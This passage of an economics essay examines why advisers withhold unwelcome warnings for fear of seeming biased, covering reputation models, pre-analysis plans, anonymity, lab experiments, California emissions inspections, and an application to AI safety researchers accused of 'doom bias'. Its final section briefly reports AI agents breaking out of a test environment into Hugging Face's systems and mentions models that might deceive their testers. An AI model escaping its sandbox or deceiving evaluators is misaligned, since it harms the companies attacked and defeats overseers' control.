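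Even with advance commitment, having a scan hurts an engineer's reputation. With the original success rates, her reputation still drops to 0.57 if she turns out to have a scan, and rises to 0.89 if she doesn't. But a good engineer expects to end up at about 0.83 on average when she files, and refusing to file would take her to zero. So she files, even though she would have avoided the drop to 0.57 if she could have waited to find out whether she had a scan.

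This works when image weights are high. When they are low, commitment can hurt the listener, because a biased adviser can use it to get her way. In the earlier case, where two pumps in five are faulty, a biased engineer who doesn't care what anyone thinks of her could bind herself to show every proof that a pump is sound and no proof that it is faulty. The manager would then know that she is biased, but he would also know that when she says nothing, the chance of a fault is 62.5%, so he would stop the line. She would get it stopped 64% of the time, compared with 24% if she showed him everything. Her plan works only if the promise is binding. If she could quietly hide the proofs of soundness, her silence would mean little and he would ignore it.

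She can do even better by committing to also hide about four in nine of those proofs. Silence then leaves the odds even, and if he stops the line when they are even, she gets it stopped 80% of the time. He decides no better than he would without her. The next table gives the share of correct decisions in the manager's best equilibrium, with r = 0.8.

| Image weight | Engineers decide after the scan | Engineers commit before the scan |
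|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 71% | 66% |
| 3 | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 60% | 71% |

A biased engineer abandons the trick once her image weight is above about 1.6, because she would rather be taken for a good engineer. Orzach's Proposition 2 shows more generally that, under commitment, the listener's best equilibrium never gets worse for him as the image weight rises. The biased adviser picks whatever policy suits her below one threshold, and both kinds of adviser disclose everything above a second, higher one. Between the two thresholds, the listener does better than below the first but worse than above the second, for instance because the biased adviser sometimes commits to full disclosure and sometimes doesn't.

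### Pre-analysis plans and who enforces them

Orzach's practical example is the *pre-analysis plan*, a document in which researchers state before seeing their data which outcomes they will report. According to a review he cites, a third of economists who run randomised trials submit one. These plans are usually meant to stop researchers from trying many analyses and publishing the one that comes out well. By Orzach's argument, they can also protect a researcher who finds something awkward.

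He gives the example of a study of how admission to an elite college affects students. The researcher might want to break down the effect by race, but might prefer to omit the breakdown if the benefit went overwhelmingly to one race. If the researcher had to decide on the breakdown in advance, readers would learn no more about the researcher's motives from seeing it in the paper than they had already learned from the plan.

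A plan that the researcher can ignore doesn't commit him to anything. Orzach says that researchers can hardly ever bind themselves, so a third party such as a funder, a journal or a professional body has to do it. It needs access to the data, and it must enforce two rules:

1. The researcher may not publish results that the plan left out.
2. The researcher must publish every result that the plan included.

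The first rule stops him from leaving a sensitive question out of the plan and adding the answer later if it is welcome. The second stops him from hiding a result. The *Journal of Development Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy Microeconomics* go further and allow editors to accept a paper based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Orzach notes that the journal can then be seen as the adviser. Its editors also want to seem unbiased, and they give up the chance to reject a finding because of what readers might think.

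The first rule works poorly for warnings. An engineer who notices a leaking seal while scanning for cracks should report it, even though no plan mentioned it. But if the plant allows this, she again has discretion, and the manager can wonder why she was looking at the seal. Advance commitment therefore protects warnings about dangers that somebody thought to list, but does little for warnings about unexpected ones.

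Even where plans fit, they require researchers to think through every contingency before they start. Coffman and Niederle, whom Orzach cites, argue that this effort isn't worthwhile where replications can find the flaws in the original studies. Orzach replies that nobody can replicate a study that its author suppressed. His reply is convincing for results that researchers would have suppressed, but it doesn't show how many such results there are.

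People can also break promises innocently. An engineer might promise a scan and then find that the scanner is broken. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) considers a player who announces her actions before she knows which will be possible. Her reputation may decline on average even if she keeps her word whenever she can, but the decline is small in the periods that matter for the result.

The more serious limitation is that Orzach's good outcome depends on what people infer from a refusal to commit. If most good researchers file no plan, nobody loses standing by not having one. A third of trial economists file plans, which is far too few for a missing plan to identify a biased researcher. A rule requiring everyone to file would make a missing plan informative sooner than waiting for a custom to develop.

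### Paying the adviser to be right

Other repairs work even when the engineer has no proof. One is for the manager to pay her for accuracy, which Morris ruled out, and have every pump opened afterwards to check her report. In Morris's model with r = 0.8 and a stakes ratio of 40, a good engineer who saw a fault gained a net 0.046 by hiding it. A warning would prove right three times in four and a reassurance once in four, so a bonus of about 0.09 for being right makes honesty an equilibrium again.

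If biased engineers still warn every time, the bonus costs the manager about 0.06 per inspection on average, while honest advice on today's pump is worth only 0.04 to him. He should still pay the bonus because he also learns whom to trust later, which is worth another 0.10 at these stakes.

The same bonus backfires when faults are rare. If one pump in ten is faulty, a pump that looks faulty is still probably sound, so a flat bonus for being right rewards her for calling it sound. The manager would have to pay more for a true warning than for a true reassurance. If her inspections are right three times in four, he must pay at least 3 times as much, or she will hide the faults she sees, but no more than 27 times as much, or she will invent faults. To set the ratio within that range, he needs to know roughly how common faults are, which may be what he hired her to find out.

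It is also hard to design payments that make someone search well. *Incentivizing Information Design* studies someone who hires an agent to gather information and can pay according to what the agent finds, but not how she looked. Payment works perfectly if the agent dislikes risk or if there is a limit on how much she can be made to lose. If both are true, as they are for most employees, some efficiency is generally lost. The efficiency loss is large for searches that usually find little but occasionally find something conclusive, such as looking for a rare crack. Nobody in the model suspects the agent of bias, so this problem adds to the one Morris describes.

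### Binding the listener

In Morris's model, the good engineer lies only to protect her later influence, so the manager could remove her reason for lying by promising that this warning won't change how he treats her next one. But he would then give up the sorting and discipline effects.

He would also be tempted to break the promise. Suppose he promised at r = 0.8 to cut the load by 67% on her next warning, and her present one proves false. He now thinks a fault would be only 58% likely after another warning, so he would prefer to cut the load by 58%. On a minor pump, he loses little by cutting the load by 67% instead. But at a stakes ratio of 35, just past the point where full honesty fails, his loss from keeping his word would be about as large as his loss from a good engineer's lie today.

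A good rule may also be complicated. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) studies a decision-maker who leaves costly testing to someone with different aims and commits in advance to a rule for approving the result. The model doesn't include reputation, so it is only an analogy. Because the tester can give up at any point, the best standard of proof depends on how the tests have gone and falls as testing continues. If the tester has private information at the start, the best rule can include a fast track with a lower standard, which jumps when the fast track expires. A manager who wanted to commit to such a rule would have to write all this down beforehand.

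Committing the manager to a decision rule in advance doesn't help Orzach's engineer. He would believe her scan and act on it if she showed it, whatever he thought of her. She hides it because she cares what he thinks of her, and he can't commit to a belief.

### Taking the name off

An anonymous report can't hurt its sender's reputation. In Orzach's model, anonymity is like setting the image weight to zero, and good advisers then show everything. If two in five pumps were faulty and image weights were above 3.9, an anonymous box for scans would raise the manager's share of correct decisions from 60% to 71%.

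Anonymity also lets biased advisers withhold evidence. In the example where four pumps in five were faulty and good engineers did more of the scanning, concern for their reputations made biased engineers hand over proof that a pump was sound. With an anonymous box, they would keep that proof to themselves. The manager would lose only a little under one percentage point of accuracy, because few engineers are biased and they seldom have scans. He would lose more if biased engineers held most of the evidence.

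The box works much better for scans than for bare warnings, because he can check a scan without knowing who sent it. He can trust a bare warning only as much as he trusts the average sender. If each biased engineer posts four notes for every one that a good engineer posts, half the notes come from biased engineers, and r for an anonymous note is 0.5 even though r for an engineer is 0.8. But evidence can reveal who sent it, for example if only one engineer has the key to the scanner.

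Pooling advisers' reports hides who gave a warning without letting anyone submit several. Suppose ten engineers inspect the same pump and the manager sees only how many of them warned. In Morris's example, an adviser had a reputation of 0.75 after a true warning and 1 after a reassurance. In the pool, one more true warning lowers the average reputation of all ten engineers by 0.025, so the engineer who gave it loses 0.025 instead of 0.25. The drawback is that the manager learns how trustworthy the group is but not which members to replace.

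### Hiding part of the record

A less drastic repair is to keep names attached but conceal some of what the named person did. The best-known paper on this is Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). Orzach summarises it in an earlier draft as finding that transparency aggravates the problem of political correctness and leaves the principal worse off. The agent in Prat's model makes the decision, so the result doesn't carry over directly to someone who only gives advice.

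One possible repair in the pump example is to hide what the engineer reported. Suppose a different manager will use her next, and her file shows only whether her last report proved right. With the numbers used for Morris's model, good engineers are right 75% of the time and biased ones 50%, so being right raises r from 0.8 to 0.86 and being wrong lowers it to 0.67. An engineer who sees a fault can expect r to be about 0.81 if she warns and 0.71 if she doesn't. Her reputation now gives her a reason to be honest, and the next manager still learns something about her.

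When the hazard is rare, this repair only halves the incentive to withhold a warning. If one pump in ten is faulty, an engineer who sees signs of a fault can expect r to be 0.64 after a warning and 0.86 after a reassurance, because the pump is still probably sound. With the full record, the figures were 0.56 and 1. She still does better by withholding the warning, but now she does so because she is afraid of being wrong.

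Another option is to keep the adviser from knowing her own reputation. *Signaling with Private Monitoring* (2020) considers a politician who benefits in the short run from acting on her bias but wants to look neutral at the end of her career. It finds that making her less certain of how others see her can be beneficial, because if she knows exactly, she can adjust her conduct to correct their impression. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't know whether her manager distrusts her can't tell how much she needs to pass the next pump.

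All these repairs require someone to keep past advice confidential. The next manager has good reason to ask the previous one what the engineer said, and biased engineers benefit whenever their past advice is missing from the record.

### Saying beforehand what would justify the decision

*Signaling Good Faith* (McClellan and Rappoport, 2024) studies a decision-maker who wants people to believe he follows the evidence and has no fixed agenda. The evidence will be public, but people don't know what standard he applies to it. Before the evidence arrives, he can take a "stand", a cheap-talk statement of his intentions.

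If the engineer controlled the line herself, she might announce on Monday that she will stop it for any crack longer than two millimetres. On Tuesday everyone sees the scan. If it shows a three-millimetre crack and she stops the line, she has done what she said an honest person would do. A biased engineer could make the same announcement, but if the crack were only one millimetre long, she would have to keep the line running or reveal her bias. In the most informative equilibrium that McClellan and Rappoport describe, the decision-maker effectively commits to a contingent plan, although nobody enforces it.

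The announcements are still cheap talk, and the model has a wide range of equilibria, which differ in how much a good decision-maker reveals about his standards. In the less informative ones, an announcement protects him less. An announcement also exposes a biased engineer only when the evidence doesn't support the choice she favors. If nearly every pump has a long crack, she can keep her promise for years without revealing her bias.

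The repair works only if someone besides the adviser can see the evidence. If only the engineer sees the scan, she can promise on Monday to report any long crack and say on Tuesday that the picture was too blurred to read, and the manager can't tell whether she has kept her word.

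## Do people behave this way? Laboratory, field and survey evidence

The repairs in the last section are worthwhile only if real advisers withhold warnings for the reasons the models give. For that to be true, listeners must take a message as a sign of bias, speakers must foresee this and change what they say, and listeners must end up knowing less as a result. For the market in advice to collapse, clients must also leave. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps.

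### Reputation games in the laboratory

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, ran an experiment in which one long-run player met short-run players, as the mechanic meets his motorists. They varied whether the short-run players could see the long-run player's past choices, and designed the game so that a visible record could either help or harm him.

The record rarely did harm, but it helped less than theory predicts. When a player could protect his reputation only by acting against his concern for others, that concern overwhelmed his desire to protect it.

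This result suggests one reason why mechanics still have customers. When a customer needs a new engine, giving her a useless tune-up instead lowers the mechanic's payoff today by the value of three right repairs. If clearing his name is worth five right repairs later, the tune-up leaves him two ahead. But he will replace the engine if he also dislikes harming her, beyond the concern for her already in the model, and this extra dislike is worth more than two right repairs. Customers who know this can safely hire him. If clearing his name is worth 1,000 right repairs, however, the extra dislike would have to be worth more than 997. It is hard to offer laboratory players such large future rewards, so experiments may understate how tempting the tune-up is over a long career.

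The finding applies less well to Morris's engineer, who misleads the manager for the manager's later benefit. She lies out of concern for her listener, whereas the same concern keeps the mechanic from lying.

Laboratory evidence also supports the idea that returning clients will test an adviser when one-time clients won't, as the owner of a fleet might pay to test a mechanic in the mechanic model. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports experiments with two standard reputation games, one about a chain store facing rivals and one about buyers and sellers. In the equilibrium that theory predicts, it makes no difference whether the player building a reputation faces one long-run partner or a series of short-run ones. In the laboratory, long-run partners challenged him significantly more often than short-run partners did. His behaviour was more predictable than the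 theory requires, so challenging him gave a long-run partner valuable information that she could use later.

Orzach describes one experiment that bears on advance commitment, in which Bénabou and colleagues (2020) studied people who make donations in public. Some decide directly, while others list what they would do at each of several prices before they learn which price applies. The organiser does better with direct decisions when people care little about their image, and better with the list when they care a lot. In Orzach's model, too, commitment helps once image weights are high. The donors choose the action themselves, though, so they aren't advising anybody.

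### What people say when others may be watching

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) tested whether an audience changes what people say and how much their statements still reveal. Braghieri ran the main experiment three times, with 320 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara in 2019, 551 there in 2022, and 828 at UC San Diego in 2023.

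Each student rated 15 statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Ten were about sensitive topics, such as removing Confederate statues or paying reparations for slavery. The other five were placebos on topics such as school uniforms and abolishing the one-cent coin. An exploratory survey had already established which answers students thought more acceptable on campus.

Before the questions, the computer randomly assigned each student to see one of two notices. The private notice said that their answers would be completely anonymous. The public notice said that about 200 other students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory already had their names on record. In 2023 the public group also saw their own first and last names on the screen.

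An early draft, Braghieri (2021), covers the first wave. The public group's answers to the sensitive questions were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the socially acceptable end, or about half a point on the scale. That shift was about a quarter of the gap between liberal students and everyone else in private, which was about two points. When asked whether it was acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk, students in the public group were more likely to defend disruption and less likely to mention freedom of speech.

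The effect shrank with more data. When Braghieri pools the three waves in the published paper's online appendix, the shift is about 0.13 standard deviations, or a fifth of a point. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the public group gives a more acceptable answer than one from the private group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect. The shift goes in the expected direction for all eight sensitive statements used in every wave, but none of the eight shifts is significant at the usual 5% level once he corrects for testing so many. The two groups hardly differ on the placebo questions.

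Braghieri used a pre-analysis plan. His registration for the third wave, *PC 3* (2023), named a single index of the sensitive answers as the main outcome, so the small pooled effect is not simply the best result from a long list.

A small effect is perhaps unsurprising, since the public notice only hinted that other students might learn who had said what, and those students could do little in response. An adviser whose name is on a report to her manager has more to lose. But displaying the students' names in 2023 made the threat of exposure more vivid, and the pooled shift is still only about half as large as in the first wave.

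Most of the movement came from students whose private views were further from the campus norm. In the first wave, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public. In the third wave, independents and Republicans moved more than Democrats. Democrats had less room to move, because many were already at the acceptable end of the scale. If this explained the difference, the two groups should have differed most on the statements where most Democrats were at the limit, but Braghieri found a slight relationship in the opposite direction.

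This pattern makes it hard to read the experiment as a test of Morris's model, in which the good adviser shares the listener's aims. A conservative student who gives a liberal answer may be hiding his own view. The closer match to Morris's adviser would be a committed liberal who doubts one item of the liberal programme, like the university presidents in Loury's divestment example, but comparing students by party doesn't identify such people. The students were also giving opinions, not findings, and nobody would base a decision on their answers. They may have wanted to be liked rather than to be believed next time, which is what Morris's adviser wants.

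### How much a public answer still reveals

If every student had moved one point towards the acceptable end, a listener could subtract a point and lose nothing. Braghieri therefore separates distortion from loss of information. In his model, a speaker's payoff is

concern for image × sensitivity of the topic × share of the audience who will hear × position the audience attributes to her − cost of misreporting

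More acceptable positions have higher numbers, and speakers dislike saying things they don't believe. They differ in how much they care about their image. Suppose the most concerned speaker scores 1 for that concern. Suppose also that the dislike of misreporting is 0.6 for one step, and more per step for larger misreports. Everyone then tells the truth as long as the topic's sensitivity times the share of the audience that will hear the answer stays below 0.6. On the most sensitive topic, where sensitivity is 1, nobody shades her answer if half the audience will hear it, but some speakers do if 70% will.

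Above that point, listeners lose information in two ways. Speakers with different views may all give the same safe answer, as Morris's engineers do when they pass every pump. Braghieri calls this *pooling*. Some speakers may also shade their answers more than others, which is called *scrambling*. Suppose half the engineers report wear on a ten-point scale exactly as they measured it, while the other half subtract two points. A report of 4 may then mean 4 or 6. The average report is one point too low, but if the manager adds a point to every report, all his estimates are still wrong by one.

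Morris's model leaves out scrambling because all its good advisers care equally about their image. Scrambling can make an audience's effect on information much larger than its effect on the average answer.

Braghieri couldn't observe what students really believed, so he measured how well their answers predicted other things about them. Before seeing either notice, students had said how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a charity. In 2023, the charity was Athlete Ally, which supports transgender women's participation in women's sports. Suppose we take one student who offered money and one who didn't, and try to tell which is which from their answers about transgender athletes. Braghieri's figures imply the following success rates, compared with 50% for random guessing.

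| What we try to tell from the answers | Private group | Public group |
|---|---|---|
| Who offered money to Athlete Ally | 83% | 73% |
| Who is a Democrat | 82% | 75% |

Both differences are statistically significant. The public notice removed about 30% of the advantage over guessing in the first case and about 22% in the second. *Mutual information*, a broader metric, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this metric, public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones, according to Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* (an account of the study published by Bocconi).

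The public notice might have made students answer more carelessly in general, which would also make their answers less informative. Answers to the placebo questions are some evidence against this, since they predicted party about equally well in both groups, with success rates of 57% in private and 60% in public. The evidence is weak, however, because these answers revealed little about party even in private.

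The loss is much larger than the average shift would suggest, which fits scrambling. But public answers still identified the donor nearly three-quarters of the time, so the result is far from Morris's babbling.

### How listeners read what they hear

In these comparisons, the listener knows exactly how public answers relate to what he wants to predict. Braghieri also asked other students to interpret their peers' answers and paid them for accuracy.

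In the first version of this test, in 2020, participants who saw others' public answers estimated average private opinion fairly well. They were much worse at telling who had changed their answers. Most did not realize that political ideology mattered most, and many wrongly thought that men and white students had shifted more than others. They also treated agreement with certain statements as a far stronger sign of the speaker's politics than it was.

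So listeners do draw conclusions about a speaker from a suspect message, and they can read too much into it. That mistake would make Morris's problem worse. In the earlier example, honesty failed above a stakes ratio of 34. If the manager were too suspicious and marked an engineer down from r = 0.8 to 0.5 after every warning, even a true one, honest advisers would withhold warnings above a ratio of about 17.5, roughly half the earlier threshold.

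A second version, with 656 students in 2023, tested whether listeners think about social pressure at all. Orlando reports that they tended to take public statements as sincere when nobody drew their attention to the pressure. Unlike the first version, this one gave students no worked examples to calibrate their guesses, and Braghieri found that they systematically overestimated how far pressure had distorted public answers. Listeners seem able to either ignore the pressure or allow too much for it, depending on what they are thinking about.

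In *Inference from Biased Polls* (2023), Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch paid participants to predict other people's choices. Some participants saw a sample of real choices with money at stake. Others saw only what people claimed they would do, and those claims made people look more virtuous than their choices did. This second group was reasonably sceptical of the claims, but didn't adjust its scepticism to the direction or size of the exaggeration.

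The manager in Morris's model is right on average because he knows how often advisers hide faults. These experiments give little reason to expect real listeners to do as well. A manager who believes every reassurance will run too many faulty pumps, and one who discounts all reports equally will make too little use of the reliable ones.

Speakers can misjudge listeners too. Braghieri's draft describes a study by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott in which young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. When the researchers told them the true level of support, the married men became more willing to let their wives work. An adviser may likewise withhold a warning because she wrongly expects her listener to think worse of her for it.

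Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that Donald Trump's rise and 2016 victory made people more willing to express hostility to immigration in public. They suggest that people learned from the election how common such views were. This fits Loury's argument that listeners can infer less about a speaker from an opinion once they know that many different people hold it.

### Car inspections in California

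The best evidence that clients leave comes from car emissions inspections in California, a trade close to the mechanic's. Most drivers there needed an emissions certificate every two years and whenever they changed a car's registration. Private garages inspected the cars and sold repairs to drivers whose cars failed. A fail therefore resembles the new engine in the mechanic example, because a garage that wanted to sell repairs would fail too many cars.

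Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car at inspection than to one that had failed it. For example, if 40 in 100 drivers returned after a fail, 52 in 100 would return after a pass.

A draft of Hubbard (2001) estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually reduce a garage's monthly inspection revenue by $97.69 and its monthly inspection profit by $46.71. A garage that failed a borderline car therefore had to earn about $47 on the repair to break even. In 1992, when the data were collected, drivers could get a waiver once the necessary repairs cost more than a limit of $50 to $350, depending on the car's model year. Where the limit was near $50, the profit on a repair could hardly have made up for the lost business.

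Garages responded by helping cars to pass. They could warm up an engine before the test, or be lenient when checking the equipment under the bonnet. State officials also tested randomly chosen cars at the roadside, where the result had no consequences for the driver. In earlier work (1998), Hubbard compared the two sets of results for the same types of car and concluded that private inspectors had cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. If every car that the private inspectors failed deserved to fail, a quarter of the cars they passed should have failed too.

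Some of that gap might come from owners preparing their cars for a test they knew was coming. But similar cars also failed more often at chain stores than at independent garages, and more often at garages with more inspectors. Hubbard argues that this is because an inspector in a large team gains little personally from keeping one customer happy. Inspectors also seem not to have helped drivers who had nothing to lose from a failure, since newer cars still under warranty failed at dealers about as often as at the roadside.

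Hubbard considered two other explanations for why drivers might switch garages after a fail, but the data fit neither. Drivers might have learned something about their car instead of the garage, or the two sides might have had a simple understanding that each would punish the other for bad treatment. Drivers behaved as if garages differed greatly in how friendly they were to customers, and as if they themselves had seen the results of only a few inspections, so a single fail changed their minds considerably.

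This behaviour resembles that of the mechanic who does tune-ups to keep his customers, but the motive is different. The motorist with a worn-out engine wants to know about it, and a useless tune-up harms her. An emissions repair has little value to the driver, who mostly wants the certificate, so an inspector who passes a dirty car does the driver a favour but harms everyone who breathes the air. Drivers who foresee this have good reason to come, so the market doesn't collapse. They also couldn't all stay away as the motorists did, because the law required a certificate and they could only choose between garages.

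The inspections show that clients drop an adviser over an unwelcome message and that advisers change their findings to keep them. They don't show that clients suspected bias, because drivers would also have left an honest but strict inspector. When a client has to pay for a repair that mainly benefits other people, an adviser can lose that client for being strict even if everybody trusts her motives.

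Hubbard argues that these incentives were strong because drivers could easily switch garages and were sceptical even of the ones they chose. He expects the incentives to be weaker in health care, where changing doctors is harder and patients assume that doctors are much alike. He thinks patients would benefit from being more suspicious. This should be true only if a doctor can improve her reputation by giving patients what they need, unlike the mechanic, who can improve his only by doing a tune-up.

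### What academics say about their own silence

Surveys appear to give the most direct evidence of self-censorship among experts, because in them experts describe their own behavior. According to figures Orzach quotes from Clark and colleagues (2023), nearly two-thirds of psychology professors reported that "some empirically supported conclusions cannot be mentioned without punishment," and 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in their publications.

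These answers are strong evidence that academics don't report everything they find, but they don't measure how much the public fails to hear. A professor could truthfully call herself "at least somewhat likely" to self-censor whether she would soften one adjective in a discussion section or abandon a whole study. The first figure reflects what professors believe would happen to someone who spoke up, and the Saudi study shows that such beliefs can be wrong.

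The answers also don't show why people keep quiet, because a psychologist who leaves out a finding would tick the same box whatever her reason. She may fear that readers will think her prejudiced, which is Morris's mechanism. She may think the finding is a fluke that would make her look incompetent when others fail to repeat it. She may expect a formal complaint, or want to spare a colleague's feelings. Or she may not be worried about what readers will think of her, but believe that some of them would misuse the result.

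The word "punishment" makes the answers even harder to interpret. In Morris's model, the listener believes the adviser less but doesn't punish her. A university, though, might penalise even a professor whose values nobody doubts in order to deter others, the motive Loury suspected in Jenninger's case. The two problems need different remedies, because advance commitment would help a researcher who fears what readers will infer from her choice of topic but wouldn't protect her from people who object to the result itself.

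A more useful survey would describe a particular finding and randomly assign professors to three groups. It could ask the first group whether they would publish the finding under their own names, the second whether they would publish it anonymously, and the third whether they would publish it if every reader already accepted that they were impartial. If the third group were much more willing to publish than the first, fear of seeming biased would explain much of the silence. If only the second group were more willing, fear of reprisal would be a more likely explanation.

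Political pressure can silence academics even when nobody doubts their motives. Society Speaks' *A natural experiment in economics* (2026) summarizes a study of a list of words that the United States government flagged in early 2025. After the list came out, economists at some universities sharply reduced their use of those words. They presumably feared trouble from the government, not that readers would think them biased. This drop doesn't show that their findings changed, because researchers can often report the same result in other words.

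### Which links the evidence supports

There is good evidence that an audience changes what people say, although the average effect among Braghieri's students was small. The inspectors, who had money at stake, seem to have changed their reports far more. Listeners do draw conclusions about speakers from what they say, often badly. The students' answers were substantially less informative in public, but the study covered only opinions, at two liberal campuses in one state. Clients do leave advisers who give them unwelcome messages. However, the drivers went to another garage, which is a much milder outcome than a market in which nobody asks for advice. Grosskopf and Sarin found that reputation is seldom harmful, which suggests that the more extreme outcome is uncommon.

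None of these studies shows an adviser who shares the listener's interests hiding a true finding so that he will believe her later, which is the central case in Morris's model. An experimenter could set this up with the pump example by giving one player a private signal about a pump, letting another set the load, and making the second decision more important until honest players withhold their signals.

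The stakes would have to be well above the theoretical threshold, because just above it even a slight dislike of lying would keep players honest. At r = 0.8 and a stakes ratio of 100, a good engineer gains about 0.48 by hiding a fault, nearly twice the manager's expected loss on today's pump if he had no advice. If players who share the manager's payoff still reported faults at that ratio, the model probably leaves out how much people mind deceiving someone they want to help. If they hid them, the experimenter would still have to show that they were protecting their later influence and not just their image. She could tell some players that a different manager, who would never hear of their first report, would make the second decision. If influence was their motive, those players should report the fault.

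## The AI safety researcher suspected of doom bias

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems might do great harm or escape their operators' control. Some say publicly that such systems could kill everyone, and some listeners attribute these warnings to *doom bias*, a disposition to warn of AI catastrophe whatever the evidence. A researcher without this bias who finds a real danger is then in much the same position as the engineer with the faulty pump.

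We can apply Morris's model by replacing the manager with a government official. The state is whether a hazard is real, for example whether next year's AI models will be able to deceive their testers. A warning is the suspect message because a doom-biased researcher would give it about any AI model. The official decides how far to restrict the AI model, and r is the researcher's reputation with him.

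### Does the model fit?

In the model, the official can't check the researcher's judgement before he decides. How realistic that is depends on what she is warning him about. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone can read about that attack. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot.

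Warnings of extinction are harder to check. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading developer, in September 2026 and said that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He also said that current models pose no such risk, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed on both points, though he put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Both are worried about later systems, and an official can only rely on their judgement about those.

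He may also wait a long time to find out whether they were right. In Morris's model, everyone learns the truth before the next decision. With the usual figures (a 50% chance of a hazard, γ = 0.75, r = 0.8 and biased advisers who always warn), an unresolved warning lowers r to 0.67, between the 0.75 that follows a true warning and the 0.5 that follows a false one. If a warning of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to give credit for it. But if the official acts on the warning and prevents the harm, the public sees no disaster and may count the warning as false.

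The model also applies only if people suspect advisers of bias mainly in one direction. This is roughly true for independent researchers. People who work for AI companies are also suspected of talking about dangerous AI to advertise powerful AI (the next section covers the companies' own warnings). Opposite suspicions protected the honest engineer, but a warning raises both of these suspicions, so they add up. An official might instead suspect employees of playing down the danger to protect their shares, which would make it easier for them to warn him.

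The researcher must also want the official to listen to her later. Researchers who work on policy clearly do, and many think decisions about later systems matter far more than those about today's. The stakes ratio of 34 at which full honesty failed is implausible for two pumps, but a researcher could easily estimate a higher one if she expects today's models to cause some damage and later ones to threaten everybody.

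Even so, AI differs from the pumps in ways that favour speaking up. Morris's two decisions are unrelated, whereas an official who hears that this year's model is safe will probably worry less about next year's. Silence now would therefore mislead him about the later decision too. The motive for silence also disappears if there is no later decision. Coxon said that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". A researcher who believes that has little reason to protect her credibility for the 2030s.

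### The same warning among colleagues

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In the comments on his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he mentions that people in his community disagree about whether AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone or "only" about 25%. When he wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the question thought the risk was really small, a reader objected that they had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less.

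Colleagues in a group like this may wonder whether someone who plays down the danger just wants to keep a well-paid job at an AI company. Suppose r starts at 0.8 with both the official and the colleagues, and the colleagues suspect a bias towards reassurance as strong as the doom bias the official suspects. An unresolved warning then lowers r to 0.67 with the official and raises it to 1 with the colleagues. A reassurance does the reverse. If the researcher can speak to the two audiences separately, she protects her reputation best by sounding calm to the official and frightened to her colleagues, whatever she has found.

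This matters for the evidence below, much of which consists of reports that researchers are more frightened in private than in public. Braghieri's private group answered anonymously, but a researcher talking to colleagues over lunch still has an audience. If she tells her colleagues one thing and the newspapers another, she is adjusting her answer for at least one of them, though the difference alone doesn't show which.

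### What silence is worth

Suppose good researchers withhold half their danger signals and give a reassurance instead, like the half-honest engineers in the pump example. The other figures stay the same. In the model, silence has the same effect as a reassurance if the official expects to hear from anyone who sees a danger.

| | Good researchers report every danger signal | Good researchers withhold half |
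|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hazard after a warning | 67% | 63% |
| Chance of a hazard after a reassurance | 25% | 42% |
| r after a warning, before anyone knows the truth | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a hazard after five independent reassurances | 0.4% | 16% |

A warning is still almost as strong as evidence, but a reassurance is much weaker. An official who has heard nothing alarming should still think a hazard almost as likely as not. The last row matters most when many experts are quiet. If five researchers look into a danger separately and none of them reports it, an official who assumes they are fully candid will almost entirely dismiss the danger, even though its true chance is about one in six.

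We can also measure the damage by the official's expected loss, on the scale used for the pumps. He loses 0.25 with no advice and 0.208 with full candour. If good researchers withhold half their danger signals and he knows it, he loses 0.240, so the advice loses three quarters of its value. If he doesn't know it and treats every reassurance as fully candid, he loses 0.257, which is more than he would lose with no advice.

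These figures illustrate an assumed behaviour rather than a solved equilibrium, because nothing in the calculation explains why researchers would withhold exactly half.

### Do researchers hold back?

Soares says people withhold their warnings about AI, especially in Washington. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they would give was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

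If the guests shared that fear, they behaved like the engineer who finds a failing pump and calls it worn. They also misjudged their listener, much as the young men in the Saudi study misjudged their neighbours. But Soares doesn't establish what the guests believed, and he was urging people to pre-order a book whose message is that they should worry. An official who agrees to dine with people who work on AI risk may also be atypical.

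Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar claim about the companies in his resignation posts. He wrote, without naming anyone, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Other insiders speak openly. Hubinger answered Coxon in public under his own name. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. So it can't be true that nobody inside the labs dared to warn in the second half of 2026.

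We can't infer much from that openness about whether people had kept quiet before for fear of looking foolish or of looking biased. They also had new evidence by then, including the Hugging Face attack, which could explain the change.

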